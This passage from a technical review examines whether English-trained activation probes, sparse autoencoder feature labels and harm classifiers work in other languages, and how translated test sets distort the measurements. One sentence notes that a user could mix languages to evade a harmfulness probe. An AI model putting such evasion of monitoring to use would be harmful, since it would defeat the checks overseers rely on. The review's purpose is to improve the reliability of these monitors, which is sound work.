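Across all eight languages, transferred probes still did worse than native probes after mean subtraction, while linear maps nearly closed the gap. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the languages' representations are linearly related. But they fitted the maps on translations of the probes' training questions, so the maps effectively passed the training labels from one language to another. This is equivalent to training a native probe, which suggests a more modest conclusion. Fitting the maps on unrelated parallel text would better test for a general relationship.

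A probe from another language sometimes beat the native one. In Qwen2.5 14B, the best result for Khmer, 88.2%, came from mapping Khmer activations into the Malay space and using a Malay probe at layer 29. The best result for Thai, 88.3%, came from a Chinese probe at layer 30. With eight languages and dozens of layers to choose from, some of this advantage may be luck.

Oddly, after Xiao and colleagues mapped other languages into the Khmer space, probes trained on Khmer worked better on those languages than on Khmer itself. They propose that the mapping removes irrelevant detail. It reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in English activations from 116 to 87.

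The map may effectively train a new probe, which would make the result less surprising. The English-to-Khmer map and the Khmer probe combine into a single English probe that is, in effect, trained on the Khmer probe's scores. On the training questions, those scores largely match the correct labels. The combined probe can therefore benefit from the clearer signal in English, even though the Khmer probe performs worse on new Khmer questions. Denoising may still help, but it isn't needed to explain the result. Training the Khmer probe and fitting the map on different questions would help separate the two explanations.

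### Choosing a correction

The corrections differ in what they can repair and in the data they need.

| Correction | What it can repair | Target-language data | Language detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Shifted scores | Unlabelled texts with the same class balance as the English ones | Yes |
| Subspace removal | Shifts along the removed directions | Texts in several languages, preferably translations | No |
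| Linear map | Shifted scores, rotation and stretching | Translations of the same texts; a few hundred pairs were enough in the knowledge-boundary study | Yes |

In the worked Thai example, subtracting an accurate mean would fully correct the shifted scores. It would not help with the 60-degree rotation, but a good linear map could. No linear correction can recover a concept signal that is weaker relative to the noise. None of these methods can be relied on to fix a probe that learned a surface cue, because a map fitted to translations with the same cue will preserve it.

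Xiao and colleagues also improved transfer by fine-tuning the models to translate questions. Training Qwen2.5 7B on Khmer-English translation raised average accuracy at the best layer by 2.3 percentage points, to 88%. A developer can do this, but an auditor who fine-tunes the model is no longer testing the original one.

### Errors in language detection

Xiao and colleagues suggest using a small language detector to choose the map for each input. Mean subtraction also needs a detector, whose mistakes can cause the probe to miss harmful texts or flag harmless ones. Suppose the Thai offset lowers scores by 1.5, as in the worked example. If the detector labels a harmful Thai text as English, the text receives no correction, and the probe's chance of detecting it stays at 69%. If the detector labels an English text as Thai, the correction adds 1.5 to its score. Harmless English texts mislabeled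 this way score −0.5 on average, and the probe flags 31% of them.

If the detector makes this mistake on 5% of English texts, the overall false-alarm rate in English, where the original probe worked well, rises from 2.3% to 3.7%. Confusing two languages with similar offsets would do less harm.

Language detection is hardest for short texts and closely related languages. For this reason, Qian and Scherrer supplemented an automatic detector with counts of distinctive letters, for example to tell Norwegian from Swedish. A classifier on the model's own activations might do better. Punglia and colleagues found that one had perfect accuracy on 11 languages, but each input was a complete problem written in one language. Many real prompts mix languages or write one language in another's script. No single language mean is right for such a prompt, and a user trying to evade the probe could mix languages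 deliberately.

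## Sparse autoencoder features and their English labels

The corrections in the previous section all require someone to choose a concept and collect texts. With a sparse autoencoder, an auditor can instead search an online directory for a feature labelled "deception" and check where it is active. A language model wrote that label in English, from texts that may include little or no Serbian, for example. The label is useful on Serbian text only if the feature is active on the same content in Serbian, the label describes what activates it there, and the dictionary reconstructs Serbian activations reasonably well. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

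### One sentence in two scripts

People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and fixed rules convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning the same.

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with about 100 each from news, children's textbooks and travel guides. Each sentence came in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, and Karne converted the Serbian version to Latin script. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected the results. For comparison, each sentence was also paired with an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script.

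Karne used Gemma 3 27B with *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries of 16,384 features, and recorded which features were active at the last token of each text. The Jaccard index measures how much the sets of active features for two texts overlap. It is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. The table gives averages over all layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Mean Jaccard index |
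|---|---|---|
| Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

If each text activates 20 features, an index of 0.39 means that two texts share about 11, compared with about five for unrelated sentences. The overlap between English and Russian was highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57. Brinkmann and colleagues found shared features for grammatical categories, and Karne's result suggests that languages also share many features for content. The overlaps were smaller in Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of dictionaries, but followed a similar pattern.

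### Counting misses

A large overlap doesn't guarantee that any particular feature works in both languages. To test individual features, Karne selected those that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Their labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, which covers four layers of this model. A language model then discarded about a third of the labels because they were not purely about content, such as those describing punctuation or a script.

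One of the remaining features, at layer 53, is labeled "political leaders". It was active on an English sentence about Hu encouraging developing countries to avoid an old path and on the Russian paraphrase, so this feature and sentence form one test pair. The feature was also active on the Serbian Latin version but not on the Cyrillic one, which counts as a miss. In about 480 of the 1,392 test pairs at layer 53, the feature was inactive on the Cyrillic version, a miss rate of 34.6%. The table shows the miss rates in percent.

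| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Unrelated Russian sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 76.8 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 82.1 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 | 96.0 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 | 95.1 |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Serbian Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The sentences are identical apart from their script, so differences in meaning can't explain the gap. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script during training.

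At layer 16, the features were active on almost a quarter of unrelated Russian sentences (last column), so some of the low miss rates there reflect unselective features. But misses in Serbian Cyrillic also rose from 25.9% at layer 40 to 34.6% at layer 53, and a change in selectivity probably doesn't explain that rise, because the features were about equally selective at both layers.

The gap between English and Serbian also appeared in smaller Gemma 3 models. At the deepest layer tested, with labels from Google's Gemini, the average Serbian miss rate was 53.8% in the 1B model, 32.6% in the 12B and 26.3% in the 27B. The English rates were between 5.9% and 10.0%. Karne did not measure miss rates in other model families.

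### What a miss can mean

The selection method favours English and Russian, because every feature in the test had already been active on a version of the sentence in those languages. Suppose each feature worked in a random 70% of languages, with Serbian no worse than the rest. Features chosen because they worked in English and Russian would always work in those two languages but fail 30% of the time in Serbian. The gap between English and Serbian therefore doesn't prove that the model represents Serbian less well, but it does show that a feature that works in both English and Russian can still fail in Serbian, which is what matters to someone choosing features from English text.

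Karne therefore treats the Serbian miss rates as upper bounds. The comparison between scripts is fairer, because neither Serbian version was used to select features and each shares its alphabet with a language that was. Selecting features on Serbian and Russian and testing them on English would show how much of the larger gap comes from the method.

Reading only the last token may also produce misses. That token is often a full stop, and a feature for mice could be active on the Serbian word for "mice" but not at the end of the sentence. A monitor that checks every token might still detect the feature. Karne tried averaging and taking the maximum over all tokens when measuring overlap, but not when counting misses.

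The dictionaries Karne used were among the sparsest in the release, with a target of 10 to 20 active features per token. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, which documents the dictionaries for a smaller model, generally recommends 30 to 60 active features and a dictionary at least four times as large as Karne's. Karne found the same overlap pattern with a denser dictionary and with a larger one, but did not repeat the miss counts with either.

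A miss can also occur when the feature's signal is weaker in Serbian and falls below the encoder's threshold. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop would silence it. About 12% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds, so a 10% drop would silence them. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that feature activations in a 26-layer model were about 20% weaker in medium- and low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A uniform 20% drop would silence every feature less than 25% above its threshold, which by Karne's layer 31 figures is at least 12% of active features but fewer than half.

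Some of the missing features may therefore still carry a usable signal. An auditor could check for it by reading the encoder's values before the threshold, which turns each feature into an ordinary linear probe. If Serbian texts about political leaders still scored higher than other Serbian texts, a lower threshold would recover many of the misses.

Finally, a related feature may have been active instead. A model might represent the sentence about Hu with a feature for political leaders when it is in English, but with a more general politics feature when it is in Serbian Cyrillic. The model would still represent much of the content, but an auditor who checked only the "political leaders" feature would miss it. Karne acknowledges this possibility but did not examine which features replaced the missing ones.

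### Whether the label describes the feature

The wording of the labels barely affects these miss rates, since Karne used it only to decide which features to include. Including features with every kind of label gave a miss rate of 24.3% in Serbian Latin at layer 53, close to the original 25.6%. The rates measure how consistently features respond to translations. Checking whether the labels are accurate requires comparing them with the sentences.

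Karne checked 60 missed pairs by hand, spread evenly over the four layers and the two scripts. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest activations. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and clearly present in 42%. For example, a feature labelled "access to resources" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about flush toilets in ancient cities. Another, labelled "emergency preparedness", was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

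In such cases the label is already a poor guide to the feature in English, so the Serbian miss says little about whether the label holds across languages. It is unclear how much this changes the miss rates, because Karne did not check the pairs in which the feature was active in Serbian. If the labelled concept was present in 58% of those sentences too, the miss rate for sentences that contain it would stay at 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic at layer 53. If it was present in all of them, the rate would fall to

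(0.346 × 0.58) / (0.346 × 0.58 + 0.654) ≈ 0.23

Karne was the only annotator and could see each pair's layer and script, so the 58% is itself uncertain.

### Features specific to a language

A label can also omit that a feature responds mainly to one language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for such features in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. They calculated the share of each language's tokens on which each feature was active. They kept a feature if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language.

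Only 540 of about two million features met these conditions, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed a language's features, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, but its predictions in other languages were relatively little affected.

Two of the features specific to English have misleading labels that don't mention English. One label describes conversational and narrative fragments with idioms and filler words, and the other describes structural elements of formal or factual writing. Someone who read only the labels would expect the features to be active on Turkish conversation or Korean reports as well. When all the examples given to the model that writes the label are in English, they don't show whether the feature depends on the language.

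Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by their mean activation in one language minus their mean activation in nine others. Removing the top two feature directions for a language from Gemma 2 2B worsened the model's predictions mostly in that language. When French and Korean nouns were placed at the end of Spanish sentences, the Spanish features were more active on them than when the nouns stood alone, and the French and Korean features were less active. The features evidently respond to the surrounding language as well as to individual words, so a label based on single tokens could miss part of what activates them.

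### Features tied to a script

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of script than Karne did. They used software to rewrite Hindi, Chinese and other languages in Latin letters, then identified the features most associated with each language in its original and rewritten forms. In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard index between the two sets was typically below 0.3. The features for the rewritten text had close to zero overlap with those for English, so using Latin letters did not make the model treat Hindi like English.

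Shuffling the words of a sentence had less effect. The overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, which suggests that these features depend more on characters and words than on grammar.

Karne's index of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts is compatible with this. Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, including those for its content, while Verma and colleagues compared only features that distinguish languages. Serbian speakers also use both alphabets, whereas Hindi in the form the software produced is rare in a model's training data. Neither experiment tested the informal spellings people use when typing Hindi in Latin letters.

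### English-only and multilingual dictionaries

McDougall and colleagues trained the *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries on the same multilingual mix of text as Gemma 3, so English-only training doesn't explain Karne's misses. Multilingual training evidently doesn't guarantee that features work in every language, although it might still help.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* compares dictionaries trained on English Wikipedia with dictionaries trained on Wikipedia in 21 languages, for both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The architecture and number of training steps were the same. The test was to steer translations into a chosen language when the prompt asked for a different one. The table shows the percentage of outputs in the chosen language and the COMET score, an automatic estimate of translation quality.

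| Model and layer | Chosen language, 21-language dictionary | Chosen language, English dictionary | COMET, 21-language dictionary | COMET, English dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4 | 52.2 | 73.55 | 73.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.3 | 21.7 | 58.23 | 55.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 66.27 | 60.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 73.25 | 71.57 |

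Multilingual training improved translation quality, but only slightly at the best layer for each model. In Llama, the English dictionaries produced the chosen language more often than the multilingual ones. Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries, gave almost no control over the output language. The paper attributes this partly to English-heavy training data, but the paper's own English-only dictionaries worked far better at the same layers, so the training language is unlikely to be the main reason.

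This experiment says little about how well either dictionary represents text in other languages. The steering method encodes an activation h as feature strengths f, adds a language vector v to those strengths, decodes the result and adds back the original reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, this simplifies to

h′ = W_dec(f + αv) + b_dec + h − (W_dec f + b_dec) = h + αW_dec v

The feature strengths f cancel, so the model receives the same added vector however well the dictionary encodes the current text. The dictionary matters only when the researchers compute v from example sentences, and v combines many features, so the result doesn't show that any single feature or label works across languages.

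### How much of the activation the dictionary captures

A feature list describes only the part of an activation that the dictionary reconstructs. Qian and Scherrer measured the length of the remaining error relative to that of the activation, at the last token of multilingual prompts. The error was between 4% and 10% for *Gemma Scope 2* on Gemma 3 4B. It was between 27% and 55% for *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar release for Qwen models, and between 45% and 74% for Llama Scope.

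Llama Scope's errors are so large that a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. However, Qian and Scherrer do not break the figures down by language, and the prompts ended in a fixed template, such as a language name and a colon. The errors may reflect this unusual format as much as the languages.

A dictionary with a small total reconstruction error can still miss something important. As described earlier, Qian and Scherrer could switch Gemma's output to English by changing one activation near the middle of the model. At the layers where this began to work, the 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the squared length of the vector used for the switch, compared with 80% two layers earlier. Changing the whole activation put 76% to 97% of outputs into English. Changing the features they had identified as language-related left the share at 0%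 to 5%, even at four times the normal strength. A different selection of features might have worked, but the dictionary's good overall reconstruction did not ensure that a few features captured this direction.

The share of variance left unexplained is a better basis than raw error for comparing reconstruction between languages, because raw error depends on the scale of the activations. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.136 for English and 0.798 for Chinese in Qwen2.5 7B, using dictionaries trained on only 2,000 spatial reasoning problems per language. Despite the larger raw error in Chinese, the dictionaries explained 99.65% of the variance there, compared with 99.96% in English.

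The matched dictionaries from *Multilingual Steering by Design* would allow a direct test. Researchers could measure the variance each dictionary leaves unexplained in each of the 21 languages, then replace the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and record how much the model's predictions worsen. If the English dictionary did much worse on Tibetan than the multilingual one, that would show that training a dictionary only on English makes it represent Tibetan less accurately.

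### Improving the labels

Karne proposes writing labels from examples in several languages, and flagging features that respond inconsistently to translations of the same text. Neither proposal has been tested on content features, but Andrylie and colleagues generated labels for their language-specific features from a corpus in 15 languages. When a language model used these labels to predict which texts would activate a feature, its median accuracy was about 75%, similar to what Paulo and colleagues report for ordinary labels. Guessing would give 50%. On average, the model missed 36% of the texts that did activate the feature.

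Adding other languages to the corpus may not be enough. If a feature is most active on English text, its strongest examples will still be English, and its label will still be based on them. Choosing a fixed number of examples from each language would avoid this. Scoring the label separately in each language would also help, because an average dominated by English could hide a failure in Serbian.

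Flagging inconsistent features requires more data than Karne collected. The 1,392 pairs at layer 53 cover 555 features, or about 2.5 sentences per feature, which is enough to estimate an average miss rate but not to judge individual features. With 50 relevant sentences per feature, the estimate of a true 30% miss rate would have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a feature that usually works in Serbian from one that usually fails. The directory could then list these rates next to the label to show users which languages the feature had been tested in.

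A better label would not make the feature more reliable. Suppose a feature labeled "political leaders" is inactive on a third of the relevant Serbian Cyrillic sentences. An auditor could learn about this gap from an accurate label, but would need a lower threshold, additional features or a probe trained on Serbian to detect those sentences.

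## Errors introduced by translated test data

Native speakers checked the translations in Karne's Serbian experiment, but most tests of transfer use machine translations of English examples, with much weaker checks. A bad translation can remove the property that the probe should detect, which makes a working probe appear to fail. Even an accurate translation stays close to the wording and subject matter of the English original, which can make transfer look better than it would on text originally written in the other language.

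### Translations that lose the harm

Even human translators make serious mistakes. MultiJail, which Aziz and colleagues used to test their classifiers, contains 315 harmful English prompts and native speakers' translations of them into nine languages. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues had other native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions. The raters judged 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it, and in Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

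A probe that gives these translations low scores is working correctly, but the test counts each one as an error. Suppose a share m of the harmful prompts become harmless in translation, a share n of the harmless ones become harmful, and each altered prompt scores like a typical member of its new class. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − m − n)

If translation made 11% of harmful prompts harmless, a true AUROC of 0.997 would appear as 0.94. To lower it to the 0.791 that Balani and Panda measured in Telugu with hard negatives, the share of harmful prompts made harmless and the share of harmless prompts made harmful would have to add up to 0.41, or about 21% of each kind. That error rate is high, but not impossible for a small translation model working on prompts with deliberately misleading wording. For Amharic, with an AUROC of 0.561, the two shares would have to add up to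 0.88, so translation would have had to erase nearly the whole distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, translation errors mattered little on average. For each prompt in each language, they estimated how much harder it was for models to respond safely than the prompt's difficulty in English and the language's overall difficulty would predict. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in this gap. The errors did produce outliers, since 6 of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations, compared with about 2 expected by chance. Translation quality was also only weakly related to the gap in a second set of prompts made with Google Translate. Neither set includes Telugu or Amharic.

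### Translations that stay close to English

*How I Aligned Your Model* isolates the effect of subject matter by keeping a prompt's template but replacing its groups, institutions or events with local ones. The localised prompts caused failures that the translated ones did not. *TukaBench* (2026) similarly reports that culturally grounded prompts in African languages exposed more safety failures than direct translations. Both papers measured models' answers. The evidence on internal directions is less clear, because cultural adaptation barely changed the directions that Oppong and colleagues extracted.

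Translated tests can also reuse the training data. Balani and Panda trained each probe on all 450 English prompts and tested it on translations of the same prompts. Because each activation has thousands of entries, a probe can fit 450 examples almost perfectly, including details unrelated to harm. If a translation produces an activation close to that of the original, the probe may score it correctly because of those details. The English scores don't have this advantage because they come from cross-validation, which tests each probe on prompts left out of its training. Some of the success in French or Vietnamese may therefore come from the reused prompts. The overlap can't explain the low Telugu score, because it could only have raised that score.

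### Labels that translation changes

Even a perfect translation can make some labels wrong. "The dogs barks" is ungrammatical in English, but Chinese verbs don't change with number, so a Chinese translation has no equivalent error. Translators also tend to correct mistakes. Tests of grammaticality therefore need sentences designed for each language. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), for example, tests Indonesian and Tamil with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature.

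Translation usually preserves harmfulness better, but not always. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 prompts with perfect translations and unusually large gaps. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of the prompts, such as a Bengali request for someone's US Social Security number.

### Back-translation and chrF

A common check is to translate the text back into English and compare it with the original. Balani and Panda did this with the same small NLLB model in both directions and scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters two texts share. It considers runs of one to six characters, normally ignoring spaces. Precision P is the share of runs in the back-translation that also occur in the original, and recall R is the share of runs in the original that also occur in the back-translation. After averaging each over the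 six lengths,

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

Identical texts score 100. The table compares chrF with the drop in AUROC between the easy and hard tests.

| Language | chrF | Drop, Qwen2.5 7B | Drop, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 68.6 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Vietnamese | 67.6 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Mandarin | 62.4 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Swahili | 61.9 | 0.204 | 0.216 |

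Balani and Panda conclude that translation quality cannot explain why the probe fails in Telugu, because Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese have similar chrF scores but very different drops in probe performance. Mandarin and Swahili, which they don't single out, show the same contrast. The 95% confidence interval for Telugu's AUROC is wide, from 0.666 to 0.899, but its upper end is below Arabic's AUROC of 0.961.

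The conclusion holds only if similar chrF means that similar numbers of prompts kept the distinction between harmful and harmless. If the Telugu translation of the harmless question "How can I make sure I never poison my dog?" drops "never", it may be translated back into English as "How can I make sure I poison my dog?" If the test also contains that harmful question, the two prompts may be identical in Telugu, and no probe can separate them. Yet this back-translation has a chrF of 78, which is higher than the Spanish score of 76.6, the best of the nine languages. A correct translation that comes back as "How do I avoid poisoning my dog?" scores only 29.

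Hard negatives are especially vulnerable to translation errors because they may differ from harmful prompts by only a word or two. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) found that automatic metrics, including a variant of chrF, measured translation quality poorly when sentences contained negation.

Back-translation can also hide an error. A model might translate "kill a Python process" word for word, using a verb that means taking a life, and then translate it back into perfect English. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes early research in which back-translation turned a bad translation of "tit for tat" back into the original phrase.

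Generally worse translation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Telugu result, but the matched comparison doesn't rule out a larger number of small but important errors. Across languages, lower chrF went with larger drops on Qwen (r = −0.75), but without Amharic the correlation was −0.46 and not statistically significant. With only eight languages left, a real relationship could easily go undetected.

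### Better automatic checks

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) measured how well chrF finds individual errors in translations from Pali. Reviewing the 20% of passages with the worst back-translation scores would have caught only 67.1% of the major errors, even though the unusually large number of risky passages in the sample made the task easier.

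Back-translation checks work better when they compare meanings instead of characters. Moon, Cho and Park (2020) found in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* that back-translation agreed well with human judgements when they compared sentences by their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). *INVAR-Agri* notes that such scores are more reliable for whole translation systems than for single sentences, which are what a transfer test depends on.

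Aziz and colleagues used this kind of check on PolyRefuse. Similarity on harmful prompts ranged from 88 out of 100 in Khmer to 96 in Italian. Poor translation is probably not the main reason Qwen refused only 41% of harmful requests in Sinhala, because it refused 77% in Korean, where similarity was lower (92.7, compared with 94.5 in Sinhala). But harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones in every language. Aziz and colleagues acknowledge that the check doesn't show whether the translations sound natural or whether harm has the same cultural meaning.

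Another option is to compare translations from two translators. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, kept only the prompts whose two translations had a chrF above 0.3 (30 on the scale used here). This changed the rate of unsafe answers by at most 2.4 percentage points in any language. But the threshold is low enough that two translations with opposite meanings could pass.

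A more direct check is to apply the English probe to the back-translated prompts, which Balani and Panda already have. The second translation starts from the Telugu text alone, so if the probe could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, the Telugu text must have kept the distinction. The probe would have to be trained without the original of any prompt whose back-translation it scores. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because the distinction might have been lost in the second translation.

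### Human review in MultiHaluDet

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English question-answering datasets into French, Bangla and Amharic, and checked the translations through human review and back-translation. They tested a detector that uses activations from throughout the model to identify false answers. With Mistral 7B on the HaluEval dataset, its AUROC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic.

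They reviewed 100 translations per language from each dataset and found 96% of them accurate. Three of the researchers are native Bangla speakers and read the Bangla samples directly, but for French and Amharic they relied on back-translation. The 96% covers all three languages, so accuracy in Amharic could be lower. If all 24 errors (4% of 600 samples) were among the 200 Amharic samples, accuracy there would be 88%. By the earlier formula, if translation had reversed the label of 12% of both true and false answers, AUROC would have fallen from 0.984 to about 0.87, so errors at that rate would not explain the whole drop in Amharic.

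The questions are also still about American subjects after translation. In one example, a conversation about Robert Downey Jr., the false answer lists Tom Hanks in the cast of the film *Zodiac*. A model may have learned the cast from English text, so detecting this error in Amharic is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on questions about Ethiopian films. Alvi and colleagues acknowledge that prompts originally written in Bangla or Amharic might give different results.

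### Essays written in the target language

Original texts avoid translation errors, but they usually differ in more than language. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) collected 6,049 essays by language learners from nine corpora in seven languages. They trained probes on the activations of seven embedding models to predict each writer's proficiency level. They scored the predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the assigned levels and counts large errors more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Mean kappa was 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same mix of corpora, and 0.379 when the test essays came from a corpus left out of training.

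These results show that a probe can do well on original text from familiar sources and much worse on original text from a new one. A change of language may not have caused the loss, because the corpora also differ in topics, tasks and raters. In four of the nine tests, the training data already included the test language, since two of the corpora are in English and two in Portuguese. The probes were also trained on several languages at once, so the tests don't measure transfer from English alone.

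The way the scores were calculated may explain some of the drop. In a test set that mixes nine corpora, a probe can improve its agreement score by identifying the corpus and predicting its usual level. This doesn't help within a single corpus such as the Italian one, where 775 of the 806 essays are at one of two adjacent levels. The score of a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336.

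The same corpora could provide a better test of the effect of language. The Czech, German and Italian essays come from one project, so holding out one of them changes the language but keeps much of the testing method. Holding out one of the two English corpora changes the source but not the language. Comparing the resulting drops in performance would help show whether language or source matters more.

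### Comparing translated and native tests

The most direct comparisons of human and machine translations of test data measure models' answers. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), every model's average score was lower on machine translations than on human translations of the same questions. The paper concludes that machine translation is acceptable for comparing models, because it lowers all their scores, but advises more caution when comparing languages, as transfer tests do. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) provides both professional and machine translations of TruthfulQA, so researchers could apply the same probe to both and measure how much machine translation changes the probe's score.

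For probes, the closest comparison is the Arabic hallucination experiment by Alansari and colleagues. It gave no sign that translation makes transfer look better, and only weak evidence that translation makes it look worse.

Researchers could also start with prompts written in Amharic and translate them into English. If the English probe failed on both versions, the subject matter would be a likely cause. If it failed only on the originals, the change of language would be more likely. *AfriGuard* makes this kind of comparison for guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. On the African-language versions, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful text, while other guard models more often flagged harmless text.

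## Training data, language distance and tokenization as causes

English-derived tools tend to work worst in languages such as Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. Training data contains little text in these languages, their grammar differs greatly from that of English, and tokenizers split their words into many pieces. Any of these could explain the poor transfer. They usually occur together, so a correlation between transfer and one of them is weak evidence that it is the cause.

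### Grammar probes in seventeen languages

Typological distance measures how much two languages differ in structure, and is usually computed from URIEL, a database of language features. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Saman Rahbar tested whether probes transfer less well as this distance grows. On the measure used in that paper, English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish.

Rahbar tested XGLM-1.7B, which Facebook trained on 30 languages, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar trained a logistic-regression probe on the model's middle-layer activations at the verb, using about 180 pairs. Testing each probe on the other 16 languages gave 272 results. Accuracy fell as the distance between the training and test languages grew, with a correlation of −0.66.

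However, some of the probes did not work even in their own language. Native accuracy was 0.497 in Arabic, 0.493 in Turkish, 0.433 in Urdu and 0.375 in Hindi, where guessing gives 0.5. Of the 272 pairs, 116 include at least one of these languages. Native accuracy also fell as a language's average distance from the other 16 increased (r = −0.74). Some of the apparent decline in transfer may therefore come from probes that already failed in their own language.

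Without the four languages, the correlation between transfer and distance weakens to −0.47, and the share of variation that distance explains halves, from 43% to 22%. Failed probes may not explain the whole drop, because the four are among the five most distant languages. Removing them also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation even if every probe works. Rahbar examined all 2,380 ways of leaving out four languages. Only three others removed as much distance, and they gave correlations of −0.33, −0.46 and −0.48. With this set of languages, we cannot tell how much of the drop comes from failed probes and how much from the narrower range. The −0.47 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to +0.18.

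The number of training examples doesn't explain the failures, since Basque had the fewest and its probe reached 0.755. The Hindi score is so far below chance that Rahbar suspects a fault in the test, such as reversed labels or reading the wrong word. However, leaving Hindi out barely changes the correlations.

### Steering and the problem of counting pairs

Rahbar also added each language's direction to the model's activations while it read sentences in another language, and measured the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A language's own direction raised this logarithm by 6.21 more than a random direction of the same size did, which multiplies the ratio by about 500. Directions from other languages raised the logarithm by 2.85, which multiplies the ratio by about 17.

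On average, directions from all 17 languages beat random ones, including those from the four languages whose probes performed at chance. A direction that is useless for classification may still be useful for steering, or random directions may be too easy to beat. Rahbar suggests using directions from shuffled labels as a stricter control. Such directions had large effects when Bonás and colleagues tried them on Llama 3.1 70B.

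The advantage over random directions seemed to shrink with the distance between languages (r = −0.22). This trend is highly significant if the 272 language pairs are treated as independent observations (p = 0.0006), but with the 17 languages as the units, it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

A smaller example shows why the count matters so much. Suppose that of four languages, Spanish, Italian and French are close to one another and Turkish is far from all three. Suppose also that a fault in the Turkish sentences weakens steering in every pair that includes Turkish. Of the 12 ordered pairs, the six that include Turkish are distant and show weak steering, and the other six are close and show strong steering. If the 12 results were independent, the probability of such a perfect match would be 1 in 924. But the match required only one coincidence, that the language with the faulty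 sentences was also the distant one. A fault that struck one of the four languages at random would have produced it 1 time in 4.

Each language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language can affect 32 results. Rahbar's test therefore shuffled the language names instead of the pairs. For probe transfer, none of 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as strong as the original, so that pattern is not an artefact of treating the pairs as independent. The test still treats related languages as independent, although some, such as spoken Hindi and Urdu, are very similar.

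### Distance or training data

Rahbar's correlation with distance could also be a correlation with training data. Facebook's model card, *XGLM-1.7B*, lists each language's share of the text Facebook collected and its share after Facebook gave smaller languages more weight. The table shows the five most distant languages.

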